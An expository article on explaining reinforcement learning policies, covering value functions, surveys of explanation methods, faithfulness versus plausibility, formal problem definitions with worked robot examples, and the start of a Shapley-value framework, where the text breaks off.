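# Specifying and judging explanations of reinforcement learning policies

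## Policies and why explaining single decisions falls short

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The agent may be a robot, a driving system or a program that plays a game. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can meet. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at its weights why it picks one action over another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such behaviour understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus even on how to classify the methods.

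The field borrowed many of its tools from work on classifiers, programs that assign one label to one input. Unlike a label, an action changes what the agent will face next, and its purpose is often an effect several steps later. Even a very small example shows how much trouble this difference causes.

### A robot with two states

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write it as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $p$ the transition probabilities, $r$ the expected rewards and $\gamma$ the discount factor. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. It receives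 a reward with expected value $r(s, a, s')$. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily future rewards count.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning describes a robot that collects empty cans. The only two states are a high battery and a low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. The course notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* give a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot. The robot collects no cans on the way to the charger or on a step in which the battery runs out.

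Suppose searching brings in 2 cans per step on average and waiting brings in 1. Searching with a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.8 and low otherwise. Searching with a low battery runs it out with probability 0.5, in which case someone rescues the robot and charges it. The discount factor is 0.9. One run might go: high, search, 2 cans, low, recharge, nothing, high, search, and so on. This record of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory.

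The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Two value functions measure how much return to expect under a policy $\pi$. One starts from a state, the other from a state and a chosen action, after which the agent goes back to following $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

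The sum runs over the states the action may lead to. Each term is the probability of reaching a state multiplied by the total of the reward for the step and the discounted value of that state.

Under the policy "search when high, recharge when low", a robot with a low battery recharges, which earns nothing and leads to a high battery, so $V(\text{low}) = 0.9\,V(\text{high})$. Searching on a high battery gives $V(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[0.8\,V(\text{high}) + 0.2\,V(\text{low})]$. Solving the two equations gives $V(\text{high}) \approx 16.95$ and $V(\text{low}) \approx 15.25$. We can use these values to compare the robot's three possible actions on a low battery.

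| Action on a low battery | Expected reward now | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | 13.99 |
| Wait | 1 | 14.73 |
| Recharge | 0 | 15.25 |

Recharging is the best choice even though waiting gives a larger immediate reward. The policy is optimal here, but that depends on the transition probabilities. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* finds the same policy under its basic settings, but raising a transition probability to 0.9 makes searching the best action in both states. The same happens with the figures above if a low battery survives a search nine times in ten.

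Real tasks have far more states, and a state is normally a list of state features, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, such as position, speed and battery level. The table of Q values is then too large to write out, so a learning algorithm uses a neural network to estimate the Q values or the policy itself. These estimates may be wrong, so an agent can act on a predicted return that differs from the return it will get.

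### Local and global, post-hoc and readable by design

Saulières distinguishes local explanations, which concern one choice of action, from global explanations, which describe the policy as a whole. This distinction recurs throughout the literature, though *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses "global" more broadly, to include explanations of the MDP and of how the agent learns. A working group at a 2024 Schloss Dagstuhl seminar pointed out that sequences complicate the distinction. In the seminar's report, *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* by Baier, Keane and colleagues, the group measures locality by both the number of states and the length of time an explanation covers. An explanation of one long trajectory covers a long time but few of the states the agent could meet. An explanation of how the agent brakes at any junction in the city covers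 many states but only a short time in each case.

Explanations also differ in when they arise. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a policy that was not designed to be readable. Another approach restricts the policy from the start to a form people can follow; *TREX* (2026) gives decision trees and short programs as examples. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a surrogate policy, which is a simpler, readable policy that imitates the original.

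Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against taking on trust that a model is interpretable by design. A policy readable by design seems safer because there is no gap between the explanation and what it explains. But researchers had considered attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words above others, inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning. The warning applies less to a small decision tree that actually chooses the actions. Even so, a readable policy can leave out why its actions are good. The can-collecting robot's policy is two lines long and anyone can read it, but it contains nothing about why recharging is a good idea.

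### What an explanation made for classifiers leaves out

Feature attribution scores how much each state feature contributed to a choice. Suppose we use it to explain why the robot went to the charger. It correctly attributes the choice entirely to the battery level, which is the only state feature.

If the penalty for a rescue rises from 3 to 30, the policy stays the same. So do $V(\text{high})$, $V(\text{low})$ and every trajectory the robot could produce, because under this policy it never searches on a low battery. Yet the Q value of searching on a low battery drops from 13.99 to 0.49, and the advantage of recharging over searching grows from about 1.3 to almost 15. An operator thinking of overriding the robot would want to know how much worse searching would be, but the battery's attribution score is the same in both cases.

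In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview from AAAI 2026, Baier, Keane and colleagues point out that feature attribution on a policy network may reveal what influenced the choice of an action. It does not clarify how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Topin and Veloso criticize explaining single decisions by input features for the same reason in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their method groups similar states and maps the transitions between the groups, so that a reader can place one decision among the ones likely to follow. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that an agent reaches a state only because of earlier states and actions, so the causes of a decision can lie in the past as well as in the future.

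There is some experimental evidence, although it comes from agents built on language models. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, began with an ordinary classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT. Attribution worked well there, and the ranking of influential words changed little when the researchers perturbed the inputs (rank correlation 0.86). They then collected 50 runs of an agent on airline customer-service tasks and had a second language model mark each run for six kinds of fault. They trained a simple model to predict success from these marks and applied attribution to it. This ranked the faults sensibly over all runs, but it could not show what had gone wrong in any particular run. The marked logs were more useful for that. They also showed that the agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs, compared with 19%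 of successful ones.

These percentages correspond to 10 failed runs and 6 successful ones, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, the attribution explained a predictor of success rather than the agent's choice of action, and the marks are one model's interpretation of a log. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking of what matters on average is a poor tool for finding where one run broke down, but it does not show that attribution fails on a policy.

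Single decisions can still be worth explaining. *STACHE* (2025) argues that the single action is what matters in some critical situations, and offers a method for tasks with discrete states. For a given state, the method finds the connected region of states in which the policy chooses the same action, along with the smallest changes that would make it choose another. Competent policies had narrow regions for actions that need precision, such as picking something up, and broad ones for general navigation. Engineers can use these regions to look for brittle behaviour, but the method doesn't explain why the policy takes an action in a particular region.

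Baier and colleagues argue in their Dagstuhl report that explanations of isolated actions miss the complexity of sequential decisions, and that summaries of entire policies are often too high-level to help. Few methods explain sequences of actions, which lie between the two. Saulières sorted the literature by what each method explains and found only 13 works on sequences, compared with 176 on policies and 90 on single actions. He attributes this to the influence of classifiers, for which one explains either a decision or the model.

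### Three objects of explanation

"Explain the agent" can mean many things, so it helps to list what there is to explain. The AAAI overview by Baier and colleagues identifies three objects of explanation.

The category "decision sequence and its influences" covers the actions the agent took or will take, the states it passes through, its objectives, and comparisons with other sequences it might have followed. The influences include the task, the agent's history and human input. In reinforcement learning, this category ranges from one local decision to the whole policy and includes the training data that shaped them. All 13 of Saulières's sequence-level works fall into this category, as do most of the others.

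The decision-making algorithm is the process that produced the behaviour. For a reinforcement learning agent, this is the learning method, including how it explored and how it assigned credit for later rewards to earlier actions. Baier and colleagues expect mostly technical users to ask about the algorithm.

The environment is the world as the agent's model represents it, and any mismatch between that model and reality. Explaining the environment may mean explaining why the MDP has its particular states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor.

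The question of why the robot went to the charger has a different answer for each object. The first is that the battery was low and a full charge allows many steps of searching. The second is that the robot searched on a low battery often enough during training for its estimate of that action's value to fall below its estimates for the others. The third is that its designers set a penalty of 3 for each rescue, and half of all searches on a low battery end in one. All three can be true together, but they are useful to different people. A designer who finds the robot too cautious needs the last answer, because with these figures retraining would change the policy only if the rescue penalty fell below about 0.47.

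The environment can also change after training. If the robot is given a better battery that survives nine in ten low-power searches, searching becomes the better choice, but the old policy will still recharge. An explanation that cites the risk of a flat battery correctly describes the conditions under which the robot learned, but it misleads anyone who thinks it describes the robot's present situation.

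The division is loose. The Dagstuhl report treats rewards both as an influence on the decision sequence and as part of the environment, and the seminar's reinforcement learning group preferred to treat the task as a separate component from the agent and environment. This hardly matters to someone commissioning an explanation, as long as they say which object the question is about. Otherwise, a good answer about one object can be mistaken for an answer about another.

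### True of the policy, and understood by a person

Any explanation should be true of the policy and should help the person who receives it understand the policy better. These requirements are separate. Handing over the network's weights meets the first but completely fails the second. An explanation that is clear but false is harder to notice. "It recharges so as not to get stranded" is clear and satisfying, but it would sound just as good if the robot had merely learned to copy a human operator who liked to recharge early.

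Jacovi and Goldberg, who work on language processing, call the first property faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A plausible but false explanation convinces people without helping them understand. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

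Testing explanations on users may not catch such cases, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve even though every explanation is false.

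They conclude that human judgement should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. This seems correct as a rule against asking people whether an explanation looks right, but it is too strong as a general claim. Anyone can check an explanation of the can-collecting robot, since every number in that example is known, and a researcher can build larger test cases in the same way.

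A large network has no such answer key. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess the faithfulness of language model explanations through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary by task or model. Surveys of reinforcement learning at least define the two demands separately. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same main title as Saulières's, lists fidelity, which it defines as how faithful an explanation is to the model's true prediction, separately from relevance to an audience and the mental effort an explanation requires.

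Saulières argues that every method should have a user study, but only 55 of the 238 works he places squarely within the field ran one. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, even user studies of all 238 would show only which explanations people can use, not which are true.

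## Stating the problem and the parts a framework needs

To check whether an explanation is true, people have to know what it explains and what would make it wrong. The survey *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) formally defines a family of explanation problems for agents that rely on deep neural networks, lists the components a system needs to solve them, and sorts 32 existing methods accordingly. It aims to help operators, the people who work alongside an agent and must decide when to trust it and when to take over.

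To make the definitions concrete, suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. At one junction it can take the main corridor, which takes two minutes, or the service corridor, which takes five minutes and has nobody in it. It can also turn back to its charger. The robot gets 10 points for a delivery, and loses 1 point for each minute and 0.4 points for each person it passes. Ignoring discounting, a delivery through the main corridor with $n$ people in it earns $8 - 0.4n$ points, and one through the service corridor earns 5. The service corridor is therefore better when there are eight or more people in the main corridor.

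The robot has learned something slightly different. Its network estimates the return of each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate. When its charge is 40% or more, it switches to the service corridor at six people. Between 20% and 40%, it switches at nine, and below 20% it goes to the charger.

### The notation

Vouros writes $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, such as the weights of a network. The reward model is $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$. Both take their inputs from $M$, a set of real-world features such as the robot's charge and the number of people in the corridor. $E$ is the environment. Learning means finding the parameters that give the highest expected return over $H$ steps:

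$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r_\phi(s_t, a_t; E)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory. For the delivery robot, $\phi$ consists of only three numbers: 10, −1 and −0.4.

Another function, $f$, exposes information about the agent's models. For example, $f(\theta)$ might return Q values, feature importance scores, sample runs or the raw weights, and $f(\phi)$ does the same for the reward model. The agent's response, $\sigma$, can be a single action, a trajectory or a skill (a reusable routine such as recharging).

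On this account, an explanation is meant to change what a person expects the agent to do. $P(\sigma \mid f(\theta); E)$ is the model of the agent's responses that someone infers from what they know of its policy, and $P(\sigma \mid f(\phi); E)$ is the model they infer from its objectives. The two can differ. When there are six people in the main corridor, a supervisor who knows only the robot's rewards will expect it to go that way, while one who has seen how the policy behaves will correctly expect it to take the service corridor.

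### The explanation problems

Vouros adapted the problem classes from a 2018 survey of methods for explaining classifiers by Guidotti and colleagues. The broadest is the model explanation problem, which concerns the overall logic of the agent. The task is to find

$$X \in \mathcal{X} \quad \text{through} \quad c_g\big(f(\theta), f(\phi); E\big), \quad \text{provided via} \quad \epsilon_g(c_g)$$

The inputs are the information $f$ provides about the policy and the objectives in a particular environment. The output $X$ is a global explanation in $\mathcal{X}$, a domain that people can interpret, such as sentences or diagrams. An explanation logic $\epsilon_g$ must derive $X$ from an interpretable model $c_g$. For the delivery robot, $X$ could be one page with the switching rules and the reward weights.

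Someone may want only the switching rules or only the reward weights from that page. The switching rules solve the policy model explanation problem, which uses $c_{gp}(f(\theta)[f(\phi)]; E)$. The square brackets mark an optional input, since the person may already know the objectives. The reward weights solve the objectives model explanation problem, which uses $c_{go}(f(\phi); E)$.

A question about one occasion belongs to the outcome explanation problem, which adds the current state $s_t$ to the inputs and calls for a local explanation:

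$$X \in \mathcal{X} \quad \text{through} \quad c_l\big(f(\theta), f(\phi), s_t; E\big), \quad \text{provided via} \quad \epsilon_l(c_l, s_t)$$

"Outcome" is a confusing name because it refers to the agent's response, not to what happens in the world afterwards. The response may be an action, a skill or a trajectory in $s_t$ at time $t$. This problem also divides into a part about the response, with $c_{l\sigma}(f(\theta)[f(\phi)], s_t; E)$, and a part about the objectives, with $c_{lo}(f(\phi), s_t; E)$.

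Suppose the robot reaches the junction with a 60% charge, finds six people in the main corridor and takes the service corridor. A local explanation of the response is that there were at least six people in the main corridor. A local explanation of the objectives is that the main corridor was worth 5.6 points and the service corridor 5. We need both explanations to see that the robot took the worse route by its own rewards.

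The model inspection problem is more modest:

$$r = R\big([f(\theta)] + [f(\phi)]; E\big)$$

In this formula, $r$ is a presentation of some element or property of the agent's models, not a reward, and $R$ produces it from the policy, the objectives or both. At the junction, $R$ might print the network's estimates, say 4.8 for the main corridor and 5.1 for the service corridor. An engineer would see that the network undervalues the main corridor, but a supervisor would learn little from them about what the robot will do tomorrow with five people in its way. Vouros accepts that inspection need not lead to any understanding of the policy.

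### The components, from the network to the reader

The pipeline starts with the agent's models. The policy model maps state features to a probability for each action, and the reward model maps a state and an action to a reward. The agent may also have models of value and of how the environment changes. If a supplier withholds the reward model, nobody can explain the agent's objectives. The delivery robot's early switch to the service corridor would then look like a deliberate preference for avoiding people, when it is an estimation error.

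Next, $f$ takes elements from these models and passes them on. Without it, only a record of what the agent did remains. If the main corridor never held six or seven people during recording, the record fits a switch at six, seven or eight equally well. $R$ receives the same elements from $f$ and displays them without further interpretation. Explanations are possible without $R$, but engineers then cannot easily trace a strange one back to the network.

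The interpretable model $c$ turns these elements into content, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. Some methods skip it. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 algorithm by Amir and Amir, uses Q values to find states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward, then shows people short clips of the agent around those states. Viewers have to find the general pattern themselves. Vouros raises this problem for a related method that shows critical states, because viewers may struggle to work out what the agent does in states they have not seen. For example, viewers could not tell from clips of the delivery robot avoiding a crowd of 15 that it switches at six.

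The framework is also inconsistent about HIGHLIGHTS. Vouros defines the policy explanation problem as finding an explanation through an interpretable model $c$, but classes HIGHLIGHTS as addressing that problem while noting that it has no such model. Either $c$ is optional or the clips HIGHLIGHTS produces are not a solution. Making $c$ optional seems better, since well-chosen examples can teach someone something about a policy.

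The explanation logic $\epsilon$ receives $c$ and selects what the user will see and in what form. Vouros calls the content in $c$ an "interpretation" and what reaches the user an "explanation". When $\epsilon$ is missing, the user gets the whole interpretable model, relevant or not. Conservative Q-Improvement, for example, learns a policy as a small decision tree but includes no method for presenting the tree. Six of the 32 methods in the survey have no specified form of presentation. The form can matter as much as the content, because a long explanation of an urgent problem may be useless to an operator. Vouros uses "transparency" for explanations that respect such practical limits, and found no comprehensive framework that provides them.

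The model $c$ can replace part of the agent or be a surrogate for it, and there are two ways to train a surrogate. In distillation, researchers build it from the agent's internal models, while in mimicking, they fit it to a record of the agent's interactions with its environment. The boundary is blurry because Vouros allows mimicking methods to use the values the agent assigns to states and actions, which come from inside the agent. A 2019 paper by Coppens and colleagues has "distilling" in its title, but Vouros classes its method as mimicking. These labels are therefore less useful for choosing a method than knowing exactly what access it needs and how closely the surrogate agrees with the agent. Measuring that agreement is a separate problem.

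Vouros discusses accuracy requirements at some length, but no component in the pipeline checks whether the result meets them. Predictive accuracy concerns how good the agent's own choices are, and descriptive accuracy concerns whether an explanation picks out the elements that affect those choices. A separate interpretable model must also reproduce the agent's responses with fidelity.

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) present a framework that includes evaluation as an explicit step. It generates explanations as text, converts them into a set of rules, improves their quality and evaluates them. They tested it in three open-source environments and a telecommunications task, and report that the rules can perform satisfactorily on certain tasks. Converting text into rules is useful because anyone can then run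 the rules and see what they do. However, rules can perform well without accurately describing the policy. For example, a rule that sends the delivery robot down the service corridor when there are eight or more people would earn more points than the robot's own policy, but would describe that policy incorrectly.

### Following causes from perception to outcome

All of these problems concern the agent's actions or goals. Suppose a parcel arrives 20 minutes late because a cleaner's trolley was blocking the service corridor. Neither the policy nor the rewards can explain the delay. The environment $E$ appears in every definition, but only as a fixed background. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) covers such cases because it traces the causes of an outcome.

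The Causal XRL Framework (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning) adapts a psychological model by Böhm and Pfister of how ordinary people explain behaviour. It has seven parts. An outcome comes from an action of the agent or from an event outside its control. The action follows from a goal, which depends on the agent's disposition, a temporary internal condition such as a changed safety setting. The disposition depends on what the agent perceives and on expectations, meaning the laws, rules and customs that people apply to it.

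A more elaborate delivery robot might have a cautious mode. Its camera counts six people, the building's rules require robots to keep clear of groups, and the robot enters the cautious mode. It now puts avoiding people ahead of saving time, so it takes the service corridor, where it meets the trolley and arrives late. Few people would want an explanation that includes every step, so the framework allows explanations to skip some, just as someone with a scratched hand may say only that they tripped.

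The robot in the original example has no modes and one fixed goal. For agents like this, Dazeley and colleagues offer a simplified version of their framework with only perception, action and outcome. They judged that it covered most of the research at the time, and they knew of no work in reinforcement learning that explained events, expectations or changes of disposition.

Even the simplified version distinguishes what the policy observed from what was actually there, which Vouros does not. If the camera counts two coat stands as people, "there were six people" accurately describes the policy's input but not the corridor. An operator who can't tell a perception error from a decision error won't know whether to clean the lens or retrain the network.

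The framework is a good list of things to ask about, but an answer can fit it without being true, because its arrows represent the causes that people typically cite. Dazeley and colleagues acknowledge that the psychological model they started from does not necessarily give the full and direct sequence of causes. They also observe that, without a model of the environment, reinforcement learning essentially produces a habit rather than a goal. An explanation could therefore follow every arrow and still attribute a goal to a network that has none. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations.

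Dazeley and colleagues list several kinds of question, including contrastive ones (why not another action?) and counterfactual ones (what would have to change for the agent to act differently?), but they later assign the task of identifying the necessary change to contrastive explanations instead. Anyone commissioning an explanation should therefore write out the full question rather than rely on either label.

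Answering every question at once can overload people. Dazeley and colleagues cite a study of 124 non-experts by Anderson and colleagues, in which people understood an agent better when they received explanations of both its perception and its behaviour. However, the combination placed a disproportionately high mental load on them. Dazeley and colleagues therefore propose a dialogue in which the agent first checks the assumptions behind a question. For example, "Why did you leave my parcel at reception?" assumes that the robot detected the parcel. If the assumptions hold, the agent gives its most general explanation and adds detail only if the person is not satisfied. In Vouros's terms, this gives the explanation logic an order for presenting information and a point at which to stop.

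### Sorting by target, and where the schemes disagree

Saulières divides methods first by whether they explain a policy, a sequence or a single action, and then by how they do so. Half of the works that explain policies produce a readable policy. Of the rest, 49 make some part of the MDP readable, 29 summarize the policy and 10 offer visual analysis. Works that explain sequences compare what happened with an alternative, pick out the important elements or make the MDP readable. Works that explain single actions point to the features that mattered or to the expected outcomes, such as future states and rewards.

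All three schemes distinguish a single choice from longer-run behaviour, and all three allow an explanation to draw on what the agent observes or on where its actions lead. Saulières's division of action explanations into features and expected outcomes is close to the split between perception and action in the simplified causal framework. The schemes agree less when they are used to classify the same work.

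| Method | Vouros | Saulières | Dazeley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah: describes a robot's behaviour using predefined predicates | Outcome explanation | Policy, through a readable MDP | Perception and action |
| Van der Waa and colleagues: compares the agent's runs with runs of an alternative policy | Policy explanation | Sequence, through a counterfactual | Action, by contrast |
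| Zahavy and colleagues: maps the internal activity of a game-playing network | Policy explanation and inspection | Policy, through visual analysis | Perception |
| Verma and colleagues: searches for a program that imitates a network | Policy explanation | Policy, through a surrogate | Perception |

Van der Waa's method could reasonably be said to explain an action, a sequence or a policy. It starts with a user's question about an alternative action in one state, builds an alternative policy from that question, and compares simulated runs of the alternative and original policies. A request for "a policy-level explanation" could therefore produce quite different things depending on which survey the supplier follows.

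Each scheme leaves something important undefined. Saulières's taxonomy helps people find methods, but it does not specify what inputs a method needs or when its result is correct. Dazeley and colleagues do not define what their arrows correspond to inside a neural network. Vouros is the most precise of the three about inputs and outputs, but never says what makes a model interpretable.

### Does the formal definition define enough?

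Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, that research on explainable AI in general has developed methods before deciding what they are for. They used a language model to record the claims made in 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, and only 11% formally defined their goal. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the percentages are approximate. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

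They recommend that anyone proposing a method define the problem well enough to specify what is being explained and to whom. The definition does not have to be purely mathematical. Their example of good practice is the counterfactual explanation of a classifier, which has the clear objective of finding the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue against leaving definitions of explainability until later. Deep learning advanced for years ahead of its theory, but they point out that it had a clear signal of progress, since predictions measurably improved, while explainability has no such signal. Research on reinforcement learning supports their argument. Saulières found that only 55 of 238 works compared their explanations with those of other methods in the field. Without comparisons, it is hard to see how better methods would replace worse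 ones.

The position paper ends with a checklist of five requirements: a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness suited to the goal, a concrete application, and evaluation with people in the intended setting. Vouros's specification is a good test case for this checklist because it is far more formal than most.

The symbols in the definitions specify whether the explanation targets the policy or the objectives, whether it is local or global, and which state it concerns. They specify the audience less well. The text discusses operators, but no symbol represents them. An engineer's chart and a supervisor's sentence both belong to a "human interpretable domain", and the definitions provide no basis for preferring either. One remedy is to include the observer's expectations in the problem definition.

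Vouros's definitions are also somewhat circular. An explanation is the presentation of an interpretation, an interpretation is the content that an interpretable model provides, and interpretability is the ability to provide such content using an interpretable model. The reader never learns how to recognise an interpretable model.

The most serious gap in the formal definition is that, taken literally, no experiment could show that an explanation has failed. Suppose a model $c_g$ ignores its inputs and always contains the sentence "The robot chooses whichever route is best for everyone." The sentence is in plain English, the model is very simple, and an explanation logic can print the sentence. This meets every condition in the definition, even though the sentence is false. Vouros's remarks on fidelity would rule it out, but they are not part of the definition. To fix this, the definition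 needs a condition that connects $X$ to $\pi_\theta$, and it must specify the states in which that condition must hold and how much error is acceptable.

On the last two requirements, Vouros has a specific group of users in mind but leaves human factors outside the survey's scope. None of the experiments it reviews involved operators in real-world settings, even simulated ones. This omission reflects the state of the field more than a fault in the definitions, but it is easy to overlook when a definition doesn't include an observer.

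### A specification for the delivery robot

The table below fills in Vouros's components for one request about the robot and adds the missing conditions. The observer is a floor supervisor who wants to know whether to override the robot when it takes the long way round.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment $E$ | One office floor; the main corridor takes 2 minutes and the service corridor 5 |
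| Policy $\pi_\theta$ | The installed version of the network; any retraining voids the explanation |
| Observer | A supervisor who knows the building but not machine learning |
| Use | Deciding whether to send the robot back to the main corridor |
| Question | Why did it take the service corridor and not the main corridor just now? |
| Explanatory target | One action in one recorded state $s_t$ |
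| Access to the policy, $f(\theta)$ | The chosen action for any headcount and charge an engineer enters |
| Access to the objectives, $f(\phi)$ | The three reward weights |
| Response model $c_{l\sigma}$ | A number $k$, the headcount at which the robot switches at its current charge |
| Objectives model $c_{lo}$ | The points each route would earn |
| Explanation logic $\epsilon_l$ | A fixed template that gives the headcount, then $k$, then any conflict with the rewards |
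| Form of $X$ | At most 40 words, on the supervisor's tablet within two seconds |
| Correctness | $k$ must give the right action for every headcount from 0 to 20, with no errors allowed |
| Perception check | The log keeps the camera image behind the headcount |
| Test with the observer | Supervisors predict the robot's route for headcounts they have not seen |
| Out of scope | Delays from events such as a blocked corridor; behaviour at other charge levels |

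The correctness condition can be written as a formula. With $n$ for the headcount and $b_t$ for the recorded charge, it is

$$\pi_\theta(n, b_t) = \text{service} \iff n \geq k \qquad \text{for every } n \in \{0, 1, \dots, 20\}$$

An engineer checks it by running the policy 21 times. At a 60% charge the robot takes the main corridor for headcounts from 0 to 5 and the service corridor from 6 to 20, so $k = 6$. The reward weights give 5.6 points for the main corridor and 5 for the service corridor. The template then produces: "The robot took the service corridor because six people were in the main corridor. At this charge it does so for six or more. By its reward settings, the main corridor would have been slightly better."

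An explanation derived from the rewards alone would set $k$ at 8 and fail the check at six and seven people. The sentence about the route that is best for everyone also fails, because it contains no number to check. A supervisor who applied the true explanation at a 30% charge would expect the switch at six people, but it happens at nine, so the message has to state the charge.

The specification may also have no solution. If the network went back to the main corridor at 13 people, no value of $k$ would satisfy it. The supplier would then have to agree on a longer form of explanation with the supervisor, or report that no true explanation of the agreed form exists.

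## Choosing what to explain: behaviour, outcomes or predictions

The delivery robot's supervisor wanted to know about an action. At the same junction, someone could also ask how much the robot's observations add to the points it earns, or why its network estimates 5.1 points for the service corridor. People might phrase any of these three questions as "why did it do that?", but a correct answer to one can be wrong for another. Beechey and colleagues built their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), around the differences between these questions.

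SVERL explains behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is the action the agent chooses in a state, or the probability of each choice. Outcomes are the consequences of acting, and SVERL focuses on one of them, the expected return. Predictions are estimates of that return, which may come from the agent's own value function or from an outside observer.

The running example is a self-driving car that navigates by road signs. Each sign shows a direction and a distance, which are the only state features. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. Each action gives a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, with no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination,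 by an equally long route. Turning right at the second takes the car off the map and ends the run.

The first sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect how far it drives. Someone who asks only for "the importance of the sign" will get a number that is misleading about one of these facts.

### Dividing credit among features

SVERL scores features with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. A game consists of a set of players $\mathcal{F}$ and a characteristic function $v$, which gives the payoff $v(C)$ that any group $C$ of players would get. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

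$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{F}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|\mathcal{F}|-|C|-1)!}{|\mathcal{F}|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining group $C$. If the players arrive in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

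Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and the payoff is 1 if a vote gets a majority. Party C turns a defeat into a win only when it joins second, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. A and B also get 1/3 each, so all three parties have equal voting power despite their different sizes.

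Four axioms describe a fair division:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(\mathcal{F}) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum $a v + b w$ of two others, a player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's separate shares, $a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
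- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

Shapley proved that only one division satisfies all of them. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines a standard proof that uses unanimity games, in which the payoff is 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Nullity gives players outside $T$ nothing, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency makes each share $1/|T|$. Apart from a constant baseline, every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines the shares in every game. The parliament is the sum of the unanimity games for AB, AC and BC, minus twice the one for ABC. Party A's share is then $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 0 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$, as before.

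Nullity doesn't follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues state that it does. Splitting the gain equally among all players satisfies those three axioms but gives a share to players who add nothing. The error doesn't affect SVERL, which assumes all four axioms.

### Three games for the same features

In SVERL, the players are the state features, and the payoff depends on what is being explained. A policy gives an action only for a complete state, so the game's definition must also specify what happens when the agent cannot observe some of the features.

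For behaviour, Beechey and colleagues take all the states that match the current one on the visible features, weight each by how often the agent visits it, and average the probability of the action:

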